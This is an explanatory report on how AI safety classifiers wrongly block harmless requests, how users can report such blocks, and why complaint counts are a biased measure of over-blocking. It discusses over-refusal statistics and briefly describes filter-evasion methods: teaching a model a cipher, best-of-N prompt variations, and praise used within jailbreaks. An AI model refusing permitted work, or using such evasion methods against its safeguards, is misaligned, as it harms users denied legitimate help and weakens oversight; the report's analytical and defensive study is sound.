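# User reports of wrongful blocks as evidence for correcting over-strict AI safety filters

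## How safety filters come to block harmless requests

A safety filter is a classifier, separate from the large language model it guards, that scores each request or answer for danger and can block it. AI companies such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, use these filters mainly against requests that could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction or break into computer systems. The filters also block harmless requests from students, nurses and programmers. A block is wrongful, or a false positive, when the company's written policy would allow the request. The opposite error, called missed harm or a false negative, is letting a harmful request through.

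Users can object to a wrongful block by pressing a thumbs-down button, sending a feedback command, opening a support ticket or filing an appeal. Such a report is stronger or weaker evidence depending on why the filter blocked the request, and filters block harmless requests for several different reasons.

### From request to score to block

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the design that Anthropic's later filters build on. It starts from a "constitution", meaning plain-language lists of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production, and the permitted list includes high-school chemistry and the uses of common medications. A language model then writes large numbers of example requests and answers for every entry. The researchers vary these by translating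 them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them as jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). They then train one classifier on the requests and another on the answers. The classifiers learn to tell permitted from forbidden content using mostly synthetic text, so they can easily give a high harm score to a harmless request that is unlike any of the permitted examples.

After each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model writes, the answer classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If this score passes a fixed threshold, the answer stops there. One high score anywhere in a long answer is therefore enough to block it, even if the text that would have followed would have lowered the score.

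*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes a successor system that addresses two ways a classifier can come to flag harmless text. First, a single token with an extremely high reading can get a whole harmless text flagged, so the system averages the readings over a window of 16 tokens during training. Second, each training label covers a whole text. If two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the score for the shared paragraph towards 0.5. To counter this, the system gives little weight in training to passages that the classifier already rates as harmless.

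The successor also works in two stages. A probe that uses very little compute checks the guarded model's internal activations on all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a second classifier. The system then combines the two scores to decide the outcome. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time, but the user never notices it.

### What the threshold trades

Write *s* for the score and *τ* for the threshold. The filter blocks when *s* > *τ*. Its two error rates are then

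- wrongful blocks: the probability that *s* > *τ*, given that the policy allows the request;
- missed harm: the probability that *s* ≤ *τ*, given that the request is harmful.

Raising the threshold *τ* can only lower the rate of wrongful blocks and raise the rate of missed harm, and lowering it does the reverse. No value of *τ* eliminates both errors, because some harmless requests score at least as high as some harmful ones. For example, a toxicologist and a poisoner may type the same sentence, so no threshold can allow one request and block the other.

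Sharma and colleagues' prototype, which they set up for robustness, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. An improved version, built to the same list of forbidden weapons content, refused about 1.74%. It also let fewer attacks through in a test on sampled attack prompts, though no human attackers had targeted that version specifically. A higher threshold alone could not have produced both gains. The team had also enlarged the list of permitted content and the training data. A company can therefore move the threshold to trade one kind of error for the other, or improve the classifier, which can reduce both.

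When Sharma and colleagues added training examples generated from the permitted list, robustness against attacks improved by over 40%. They attribute this to the classifier recognising harmless chemistry, which lets it be strict elsewhere without exceeding the limits on wrongful blocks that they had set in advance.

### The safety margin

Some wrongful blocks result from a deliberate choice. A company can set the boundary so that the filter also stops requests the company thinks are probably harmless, a band Anthropic calls the safety margin. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains the practice for Claude Fable 5, which launched in June 2026 with an unusually wide margin. Under this approach, a request "has to look very clearly safe" to pass. The filter misses fewer harmful requests as a result. The margin also provides a buffer against jailbreaks, because a trick that pushes a request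 only slightly past the boundary lands in the margin, where the answer was unlikely to hurt anyone.

In a follow-up post, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories. Two of them cover dual-use requests, whose answers would serve both legitimate and harmful purposes.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
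| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block, until the company can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, patching, log analysis, reverse engineering of malware | Allow; any blocks are likely to be false positives |

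Many security professionals routinely do work that falls into the high-risk category. Their requests differ from an attacker's in who is asking and what that person has permission to do, and the text of a request can't prove either.

Anthropic blocks a large share of activities in the low-risk category, even though it does not regard them as highly concerning. The company says the margin includes many uses it "would prefer to allow", so blocks of those uses count as wrongful, and it counts blocks of benign prompts in the margin as false positives. But its definitions are not entirely consistent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later model Claude Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block, and a margin block is, in one sense, intended. Anyone comparing two false-positive rates should check which definition each one uses.

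When a filter blocked a request on Fable 5, Anthropic used a fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead. This may be a small loss for someone who needed a lab result explained, but it may amount to a refusal for someone who chose the stronger model because the task was hard.

### Three kinds of complaint

From the user's chair, a block looks much the same whatever caused it. The company has to tell apart three cases:

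- a classifier mistake, where the policy allows the request and the filter misread it;
- a margin block, where the policy allows the request and the company chose to block that band anyway;
- a policy block, where the company means to stop the request and the user thinks the rule is wrong.

Only classifier mistakes and margin blocks are wrongful blocks as defined above. A policy block may still be a bad decision, but then the problem is the rule.

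A company can correct classifier mistakes by improving the training data. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues reduced false positives by finding harmless topics that an earlier version refused too often, adding them to the permitted list and retraining. To reduce margin blocks, the company can accept a little more missed harm and narrow the band, or improve the classifier until a narrower band gives the same protection. None of these steps helps with a policy block, for which the company must change the rule or offer verified access, a programme with looser filters for users whose identity and work it has checked.

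Anthropic's biology filter blocked harmless requests through both error and deliberate policy. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the filter's constitution to exempt benign uses in detail, then retrained the classifier. Everyday questions about symptoms or coursework became much less likely to trigger a fallback. Questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered it because the company continued to treat them as dual use, and it directed professional researchers to trusted access. Virologists' reports of these blocks, however accurate, would therefore have given the engineers nothing to correct in the classifier.

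A margin block is easy to mistake for a classifier error. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes how one of the newsletter's writers asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" shortly after its launch and was switched to the weaker model. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. Anthropic later explained that it had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, so this was probably a margin block. Anthropic would therefore have learned nothing new from a report that the question was harmless, though the report might still have shown how people outside biology experienced the margin.

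Some deliberate blocks have little to do with the subject of a request. Sharma and colleagues instructed their request classifier to flag every conversation in which a user tries to teach the model a cipher, whatever the cipher conceals, because attackers use codes to get past filters. If the classifier blocks someone who is teaching the model a secret alphabet for a children's treasure hunt, it is following its instructions correctly.

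Changes in a model's rules can also turn a policy block into a wrongful one. Fable 5's rules called for blocking searches for software flaws that other widely available models could not find. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic decided to allow searches for flaws in source code but still block them in compiled programs, where the searcher more often lacks the source and may be an attacker. Blocking the same difficult source-code search could therefore be a policy block on Fable 5 and a wrongful block on Fable 5.1.

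### Measuring over-blocking without reports

Companies can learn that a filter blocks too much without waiting for complaints by running it on a sample of real conversations, on published sets of harmless questions, or on live traffic in a "shadow deployment", in which the filter records what it would block but doesn't block it. The best-known figures from such measurements are two very small percentages for Anthropic's filters. These percentages measure different things, although they look comparable.

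Sharma and colleagues took 5,000 random conversations from users of Claude.ai's free and Pro plans and compared refusals with and without a filter that covered only chemical weapons. The filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic noted in its announcement of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), that the rise was not statistically significant. The sample was too small to distinguish a rise of this size from chance, so the result does not rule out an effect.

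Cunningham and colleagues report that the successor filter flagged 0.05% of all queries in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026. This figure is a total rather than an increase, and it is a share of queries rather than conversations. It combines flags for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. The paper gives no breakdown of correct and incorrect flags.

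Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for a wider public, reports this as a refusal rate of 0.05% "on harmless queries" and an 87% drop from the original system. The paper does not establish that all the refused queries were harmless. If some of the flags were correct, the summary's wording overstates the rate of wrongful ones. The 87% figure is harder to defend because it compares 0.05% with 0.38%, which measure different things. Cunningham and colleagues also report that their own implementation of the older design had a refusal rate of 0.073% in production, so the new system refused about a third less. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but they were weaker against attacks or much more expensive to run.

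A filter with a low average false-positive rate can still have a very high one in particular subjects. When Sharma and colleagues ran the chemical-weapons filter on 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot logs, it blocked 3.4% of them on top of the model's own refusals, about nine times the increase in general traffic. The false-positive rate was 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 26% on those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers think that telling advanced chemistry from dangerous chemistry takes expertise the classifier may not have. Larger classifiers did better, which supports this explanation.

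The anonymous *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test from the model's first weeks, found the same clustering in a cruder form. It put 120 MMLU questions to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight subjects. The filter blocked 43, including all 15 in high-school biology and 11 of 15 in virology, but none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. An older Claude model answered all 120. The test is small, and its 36% block rate reflects the choice of subjects, so it does not estimate how often ordinary users met a block. At launch, Anthropic said Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Both figures can be correct, because blocks were concentrated in certain subjects. A biology teacher and an econometrician could have had such different experiences of the filter that they would have had little reason to believe each other's accounts.

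To estimate how often a filter wrongly blocks requests, a company has to establish which requests were harmless. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the sessions that were purely defensive. It then compared how many of these sessions the new filter and Fable 5's filter would block, and the new filter blocked significantly fewer. This method is better than using a raw flag rate, but the language model can misclassify an unusual but legitimate project, just as a filter can.

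Random samples of ordinary traffic contain few blocks to study. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, and counting one query per conversation, a sample of 5,000 conversations contains 2.5 refusals on average, and about one such sample in twelve contains none. If a scientific field accounted for 0.5% of traffic and the filter blocked 5% of its requests, a hundred times the average rate, that field would produce half of all refusals. The sample would still contain, on average, only 25 conversations from the field and 1.25 of its blocks, and more than a quarter of such samples would contain none of its blocks.

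A larger sample solves part of this problem. A company that logs its filter's verdicts can also sample at random from only the blocked requests, which yields as many cases as its reviewers can read. But someone must still decide whether each request was harmless, and the text of a dual-use request is often not enough to tell. Companies therefore want reports from users, who know what their requests were for and can point out problems in subjects that no reviewer had thought to examine. However, the company cannot tell from the complaint alone whether the user is telling the truth.

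## The channels for reporting a wrongful block, and what a report contains

Different reporting channels give a company different information. A thumbs-down may send it the whole conversation without the user's name. An appeal against a ban includes the name but often doesn't include any particular request to the AI that a reviewer could read.

### OpenAI's instructions to blocked users

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, runs additional automated checks on some requests about cybersecurity and biology, and may withhold answers that fail them. Users who think a block is a mistake have two options under OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*. They can press thumbs-down on an individual response, where the button is available, and OpenAI says this feedback helps improve its systems. If the checks repeatedly block a clearly benign or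 authorised request, users can write to support and include:

- the exact safety message;
- the model, and whether they were using ChatGPT, Codex or the API (the interface through which developers' own software sends requests);
- the date, time and time zone;
- the request ID, if they have one;
- a brief, redacted description of the task;
- the name or ID of their workspace or organisation, if they belong to one.

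OpenAI also said in an earlier version of the page that a thumbs-down does not immediately remove account-level checks. OpenAI applied these checks to accounts that had recently sent many potentially risky requests, and they could delay every request from those accounts. The current version does not mention account-level checks, but that is not evidence that a thumbs-down now removes them. OpenAI does not promise in either version that pressing the button will release the blocked answer.

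OpenAI's list does not include the prompt, but the request ID probably makes up for this. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts, responses and classifier outputs. If support staff can use the ID to find the logged request, they can see the text the filter checked, and the user does not have to copy confidential text into a ticket. After OpenAI deletes the log, support staff have only the user's description.

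Some users have trouble finding where to report a wrongful block. Toddd, in *Just trying to help report errors*, describes an image request that OpenAI's safety system rejected. The error message included instructions to contact OpenAI through its help site and quote the request ID, but the site had no form for this. An OpenAI staff member replied that reports should go through the site's support chat or by email, and should contain the request ID, the prompt and the model. Users following this advice might send either the full prompt or only a redacted summary.

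### Buttons and feedback commands

When a filter moves a conversation from Claude Fable 5 to a weaker model, the user can choose "Send feedback". In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Anthropic asks for reports when a block seems unrelated to any of the restricted subjects, or when the filter keeps blocking legitimate work in one of them. Reports of the first kind are likely to concern classifier mistakes. Reports of the second kind will also cover margin blocks and policy blocks, which the company already knows about.

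According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a business customer's user clicks a thumbs button, the company stores the entire conversation, along with its settings, for up to five years. It removes the user and customer IDs before using the feedback and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. A reviewer can therefore read the request in context but can't check whether the user's other work fits their stated purpose.

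The stored conversation can also lack the text that caused the block. Anthropic leaves out raw content from connectors, which link Claude to outside services such as Google Drive. Fable 5's filters check everything the model reads, including memory, files, search results and connector content, and Anthropic warns that something the user never typed can trigger a block. For example, if a nurse asked Claude to summarise a document in Google Drive and a paragraph about toxins triggered the filter, a thumbs-down would send Anthropic the nurse's harmless request without that paragraph.

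A thumbs-down on a rerouted answer is ambiguous too. The user may mean that the block was wrong or that the weaker model answered badly, and the company can't tell which unless the user writes a reason.

Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, both have a typed command, `/feedback`, but it sends different information in each. In Claude Code, it sends a copy of the full conversation history, including code. Anthropic's *Data usage* gives a retention period of five years for these transcripts. Claude Code users can also open a public issue on the software-hosting site GitHub. In Codex, the command sends logs to the tool's maintainers, according to OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI*. But *Codex Telemetry*, a file in the tool's documentation, specifies that logs are attached only if the user opts in. Otherwise the report contains a category and an optional note.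 Even when the user includes logs, the report contains only the most recent ones, up to about 4 megabytes, so it may miss a block from early in a long session.

### Support tickets for API requests

For a single blocked API request, both companies direct developers to their support teams. The API's response limits what a developer can pass on. When one of Anthropic's filters refuses a request, the response contains a message ID, the model's name, a category such as "cyber" or "bio", and a short explanation. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the category and explanation can both be empty. The response does not include the filter's score or version.

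With API reports, it can also be unclear whose request was blocked. A developer's product may serve thousands of people, and only the developer sees the category and the ID. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* recommends that developers attach a "safety identifier" to each of their users. If suspicious activity exceeds OpenAI's thresholds, the company may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may suspend the whole organisation. A developer who wants access back before the seven-day suspension ends has to contact support, and without identifiers may not know which user's requests to explain.

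### Public issue trackers

Some users report blocks in public, usually as GitHub issues. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, Mike Famulare, a research scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that the filter had fired on a bare "hello" in six consecutive sessions (Hyrax, 2026). *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes Famulare's observation that the sessions contained no project files or tool calls when the filter fired. Famulare therefore concluded that the filter was scoring the material Claude Code sends before the user's first words, such as its system prompt and tool descriptions.

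A user who reported only that the filter blocked "hello" would have given the engineers the wrong input to test, because the word alone might well have passed.

Other users can read a public issue, try to reproduce the block and add their own cases, but few people can safely publish the whole input. Users of OpenAI's community forum, for example, are asked not to post personal information, API keys or unredacted logs. A notice on the forum, *Billing and account appeal help*, directs people with suspended accounts to a private form. Public reports are therefore more useful for showing that a problem exists than for supplying the text needed to fix it.

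### Appeals against bans and warnings

Anthropic and OpenAI both tie appeals to an account. Anthropic requires banned users to log in with the banned account to open the appeal form. Members of an organisation that Anthropic has put on hold can click "Request a review", and users contesting a warning must send an email with their account information. OpenAI emails an appeal link and asks for the user ID, the organisation ID and relevant details of how the person used the account. If the account may have been hacked, it also asks for dates and payment details.

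The disputed request is harder to identify. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer called sergeykomlev describes using Codex to build a tool that exports account records from the developer's own platform. About a day after finishing, sergeykomlev received a warning for cyber abuse. The developer explained the whole project in an appeal, but OpenAI upheld the warning without naming the prompt or the policy section involved. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a user who had been writing ordinary web pages also had trouble working out what had prompted the warning.

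These are the users' own accounts, and neither establishes that the warning was wrong. They do show that when the company hasn't said what it objected to, the user can only describe their work in general terms in an appeal. The reviewer then has to find the relevant requests in the company's records.

### What makes a report usable

To act on a report, a reviewer has to reproduce the block and decide whether the policy allows the request. For this, the reviewer needs the exact input, the filter's score and version, and enough context to judge what the user intended.

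The exact input is everything the filter read, which can be much more than the user's last message, as Famulare's case and the connector problem show.

The score shows what kind of correction might help. If the threshold is 0.50 and the request scored 0.51, a small change to the threshold would let it through. If it scored 0.99, a threshold change that let it through would also let through many other requests, so retraining the classifier would be better. The version shows whether the problem still exists, since a newer filter may already pass the request. Users can't supply the score or the version, but the date and time that OpenAI asks for could identify the version if the company records when each one was running.

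The user has to supply the context, because even a complete log of a dual-use request cannot prove that they had permission for the work.

### How redaction, retention and consent limit reports

Redaction protects the user's secrets, but it can also remove the cause of the block. A security tester, for example, might replace the attack code with "I was testing our own login page". If the code caused the block, an engineer who tested only the description would see it pass the filter and find nothing wrong.

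Recovering the original text depends on how long the company keeps it, and retention periods vary widely, even within one company. When Anthropic's systems flag a chat as violating its usage policy, for instance, the company keeps the classifier scores years longer than the text. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets out a 30-day retention period, introduced in June 2026, for organisations whose data was previously deleted at once. It applies to the company's most capable models, which it calls "covered models".

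| Data | What the company keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| API use, by default (OpenAI) | Abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts, responses and classifier outputs | Up to 30 days |
| Covered models used by organisations (Anthropic) | Prompts and outputs | 30 days, or longer for flagged content |
| Chats flagged as policy violations (Anthropic) | Inputs and outputs; classifier scores | Up to 2 years; up to 7 years |
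| Thumbs feedback from business customers (Anthropic) | The entire conversation, without raw connector content | Up to 5 years |
| `/feedback` in Claude Code (Anthropic) | The transcript | 5 years |

Under zero data retention, an arrangement for business customers, the company does not keep prompts or answers after processing a request, so its staff cannot use a request ID to look up the text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that looks for misuse across several of a customer's interactions but shows staff only the category and severity of an alert. A customer who wants to appeal can share the relevant content, but the customer is then the only source of evidence and can choose which parts to show.

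Organisations with zero data retention, whose text OpenAI doesn't keep, may also need the reporting channel more than other customers, because OpenAI can block their individual cybersecurity requests in addition to suspending access.

Anthropic is moving some of the review to its customers. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which customers can store their own activity data and receive flags from automated monitoring directly. Anthropic says human reviewers are still useful for clearing false positives, but many customers, especially in regulated industries, want their own staff to do this. A bank's staff may be better placed than Anthropic's to recognise legitimate work at the bank. But if they clear a false flag without telling Anthropic, the company misses an example that could have helped it correct the monitoring. Until the system is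 ready, Anthropic is giving eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

Consent rules also limit reports. By default, Anthropic does not train models on business customers' data, but it may train on conversations they send as feedback. An employee who reports a wrongful block may have to hand over a confidential conversation for possible use in training. The owners of an organisation's account can prevent this by switching off the thumbs buttons for everyone. OpenAI says the thumbs-down button in its API Playground, a page for trying out models, appears only if the organisation has enabled feedback sharing. Anthropic disables `/feedback` by default for people who use Claude Code through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. A low number of reports from hospitals or banks may reflect these settings more than the filter's accuracy.

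### The need for notice

Users can't report a block they don't know about. Even visible blocks can go unnoticed when software handles the response. Anthropic's API returns refusals with HTTP code 200, the standard code for success, so Anthropic warns developers that error-monitoring tools will never detect them. It advises developers to record every refusal and every answer from a fallback model as separate events. Without these records, a developer might see only that some answers are empty or worse than usual.

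Claude Code users who ran automated tests on Fable 5 had a similar difficulty. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the tool recorded a switch to the weaker model in a separate log event rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's reasons for hiding one of Fable 5's safeguards at launch. Anthropic argued that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that this takes time to get right, while a hidden one can be narrower and produce very few false positives. Anthropic soon called this the wrong trade-off and made the safeguard visible. Hiding the safeguard had also made the claim of few false positives hard to check, because affected users couldn't know they had something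 to report.

The wording and position of a notice also matter. OffSeq's *Fable 5 is unusable at this point* reproduces a complaint that quotes the notice on a Fable 5 session, in which Anthropic said that a flag "sometimes happens with safe, normal conversations" and told the user to type `/feedback`. A user who reads this learns that the flag may be a mistake and can object without leaving the session. Toddd, by contrast, had to follow an address to a site with no form and then ask strangers what to do. The earlier version of OpenAI's help page gave the notice for withheld answers as "This content can't be shown". Users can't tell from this whether they broke a rule or were blocked by mistake.

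Notices that admit the block may be wrong and let users object on the spot probably bring in more reports, though only the companies' own counts could show how many more. Those counts are hard to compare over time because they can change when the notice changes. If a filter wrongly blocks 10,000 requests a week and users report 1% of them, the company receives 100 reports. A clearer notice that raised the rate to 3% would triple the reports without any change to the filter.

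Automatic fallback probably reduces reports, because a user who gets a good enough answer from the weaker model has little reason to complain, even if the notice is clear and the block was wrong.

### Signals from users who do not report

Most products also record what people do after a block, such as rephrasing the request, sending it again, switching to another model or leaving. A company could count these actions without asking users for anything. A sudden rise in rephrasing on one subject after a filter update would be a good reason to examine blocks on that subject.

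Some of this behaviour, however, follows the companies' own advice. If a blocked request is one OpenAI allows, the company tells the user to try again with a narrower scope and omit unnecessary detail. *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, an older Anthropic page, suggests rephrasing, adding context or continuing on another model. It also warns that harmless strings such as git commit hashes, which label versions of code, can set off the filter.

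Model switches need careful interpretation because many are automatic. After a fallback in its apps, Anthropic leaves the conversation on the weaker model until the user changes it back. A user who stays there may be satisfied or may not have noticed. In the API, Anthropic can send later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour, so those requests don't show which model the user would have chosen. Switching back to the stronger model is a clearer sign of dissatisfaction because it takes a deliberate step.

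A chemist who rewords a question three times looks much like an attacker starting a longer series of attempts. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. Anthropic gives this as a reason for storing requests long enough to compare them. OpenAI also describes people who probe its safeguards repeatedly, work across several accounts or disguise threats as routine research.

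A signal helps to separate the two groups only if one group produces it more often:

odds of a wronged user after the signal = odds before × P(signal | wronged user) / P(signal | attacker)

If 60% of wrongly blocked users and 60% of attackers rephrase after a block, rephrasing doesn't help distinguish the two groups. Hundreds of variations in an hour point to an attacker, but a patient attacker can send three and stop. Information about the account may help more. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists "account trust signals" among the ways to reduce wrongful blocks but doesn't specify them.

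Measures against attackers can therefore also affect wrongly blocked users. According to its earlier help page, OpenAI could extend an account's period of extra checks whenever it saw new potentially risky activity, so someone who kept retrying a wrongly flagged request might have prolonged their own delays. Anthropic charges for some API refusals, even when the model has produced no output, to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its filters. It charges only in categories where it measures few false positives, but biology is one of them, so a biologist whose harmless request the filter blocks five times pays for all five attempts.

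## Who reports and who stays silent

Companies hear only about the wrongful blocks that users choose to report, and some users are much more likely to report than others. The mix of complaints can therefore differ greatly from the mix of wrongful blocks, which statisticians call selection bias. A company that ignores this bias may spend most of its effort on the parts of a filter that affect the fewest people.

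### How reporting rates distort the picture

Suppose that wrongly blocked requests fall into groups, for example by subject. Write *W(g)* for the number of wrongful blocks in group *g* and *r(g)* for the group's reporting rate, the share of those blocks that lead to a report. The group then produces *W(g)* × *r(g)* reports on average, and its share of all reports is

share of reports from group *g* = *W(g)* × *r(g)* / Σ [*W(h)* × *r(h)*]

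where the sum runs over every group *h*. The table applies this formula to an invented filter that makes 10,000 wrongful blocks in a week.

| Subject | Wrongful blocks | Reporting rate | Reports | Share of blocks | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday health questions | 7,000 | 0.2% | 14 | 70% | 11% |
| Biology research | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 10% | 40% |
| Coding | 2,000 | 3% | 60 | 20% | 48% |

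An engineer who set priorities by the 124 complaints would start with coding and leave health questions until last, although health questions account for most of the harm. The engineer also couldn't tell from the complaints whether a repair to the health filter had worked. Halving the wrongful blocks on health questions would spare 3,500 people a week but remove only about seven reports, and a weekly total of 124 can easily vary by more than seven by chance.

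Collecting more reports doesn't necessarily make them more representative. If a bigger report button made every group report ten times as often, the company would receive 1,240 reports, but health questions would still supply 11% of them, because the shares depend on how the groups' reporting rates compare with each other.

The company also can't estimate the number of wrongful blocks from the reports alone. Fourteen reports could come from 7,000 wrongful blocks at a reporting rate of 0.2%, or from 280 at a rate of 5%. City governments have the same difficulty with residents' complaints about fallen trees and potholes. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) prove that a city can't separate how often incidents happen from how readily people report them if it ignores repeat reports of the same incident. Using those repeats,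 they found that some neighbourhoods in New York and Chicago reported problems three times as fast as others. In New York, reporting was faster in areas with higher incomes and more college graduates.

### Which users give feedback

Most public evidence on AI users concerns feedback on ordinary answers, not on blocks. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 for *Constraining Participation* (2024). Daily users were more likely than others to press the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments. Both associations were weak. Among 78 respondents who had never used ChatGPT's feedback features, about a third said they didn't know they could, which was the most common reason.

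The survey can't be used to estimate a reporting rate, because the researchers recruited partly for people who had given feedback, and the sample doesn't represent ChatGPT users in general. But if the pattern holds for blocks, an experienced programmer would be more likely to report one than someone asking a chatbot about a rash for the first time.

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) measured feedback in the logs of an AI coding assistant that Google's own developers use. Over nine weeks, 372 developers exchanged about 36,000 messages with the assistant and rated about 200 of them, or 0.6%. The researchers also had a language model judge the tone of the developers' follow-up messages, and it labelled about 7% of all turns negative. Even if every rating had been a thumbs-down, these negative turns would have outnumbered the ratings by more than ten to one. The model's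 labels matched human judgement in 85% of the negative cases that the researchers checked.

Developers who stopped using the assistant had tended to write more negative messages beforehand. The correlation was only 0.15, and people stop using a tool for many reasons. Still, it suggests that complaints could fall without a filter improving, because people who give up on a product after repeated blocks stop reporting them.

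Reporting rates also vary widely between products. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes a release of data from a public research chatbot in 2022. In that data, 31% of users had pressed a thumbs button, and 19% of conversations contained at least one rating, compared with about 2% of conversations in Google's assistant. People trying out a research chatbot may expect to give feedback, whereas a developer at work has to interrupt a task to do so. A company therefore can't safely assume that its users report at the same rate as another product's users.

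Self-selection affects even very large collections of ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses thumbs ratings of Claude's answers, warns that raters are a self-selected subset of users and may rate mostly answers that were notably good or bad. The gap between ratings and ordinary use could be wide. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system in which 34% of the feedback was positive while the estimated share of satisfactory answers was 83%. However, the 83% figure is itself the result of a statistical correction, so it can't confirm that such corrections work.

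### Whether refusals draw more complaints than other answers

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether refusals annoy people more than mediocre answers do, using two public sets of chat logs, WildChat and LMSYS. Many of the LMSYS users were comparing anonymous models. The researchers inferred feedback from what users typed next, such as a thank-you or a correction. They then looked for refusals in separate samples of answers that drew negative feedback, answers that drew positive feedback and answers chosen at random.

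Refusals made up about 2.5% of the answers in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and these shares did not vary meaningfully with the kind of feedback. This suggests that users are about as likely to criticise a refusal as any other answer. The researchers conclude that users mostly react to unsatisfactory answers, not to refusals.

This is weak evidence about today's safety filters. The answers came largely from Vicuna, an early open model, and from 2023 versions of GPT. The models themselves refused, without the notice and feedback button that may accompany a filter's block. Users who closed the window after a refusal also left no next message to analyze.

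The study could easily have missed a real difference, too. On conversations that the researchers had fully labelled by hand, their automatic method found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it picked out contained none. Errors this large make the three samples more alike than they should be. There were also few refusals to compare. Even in a sample of 1,000 answers, a rate of 2.5% is only 25 refusals, and chance could explain a difference between 25 in one sample and 35 in another.

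The study's findings on praise suggest that user satisfaction is not a reliable sign that an answer was safe to give. Requests that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average, and the researchers found examples of users praising models for complying with improper requests. In LMSYS, some of this praise was part of a jailbreak, meant to encourage the model to continue. Some users also complain about blocks that were correct.

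### What a rise in complaints can mean

Companies and journalists often look at how the number of complaints changes over time. A well-known example is Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on April 16, 2026. A week later, The Register's *Claude Opus 4.7 has turned into an overzealous query cop, devs complain* (2026) described GitHub complaints from Claude Code users whose requests Anthropic's usage-policy classifier had blocked. Such complaints rose from typically two or three a month in the summer of 2025 to more than 30 in April 2026. According to SC Media's summary of the article, users said the blocked work included ordinary software development, computational structural biology and educational material on cybersecurity.

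The number of complaints in a month is, on average,

complaints = requests × share wrongly blocked × reporting rate

The twelvefold rise from 2.5 to 30 could have happened because the filter became twelve times as likely to block a harmless request, or because the number of requests tripled while the share wrongly blocked and the reporting rate each doubled.

The number of users probably grew. Fortune (2026), writing two days before the launch, mentions Anthropic's "newest wave of customers". The same article describes a backlash from heavy users who thought that Claude's performance had declined. People already annoyed with a product may be quicker to report a block, and press coverage of other people's complaints can encourage them further. The Register's article may have prompted some of the later complaints. An easier button, a clearer notice, or a visible GitHub thread showing users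 that others had the same problem would also raise the count.

The dates also complicate the comparison. The Register published on April 23, so an April count could cover only about three weeks, and Opus 4.7 was available for only the last of them. A monthly total doesn't show how many complaints came before the launch.

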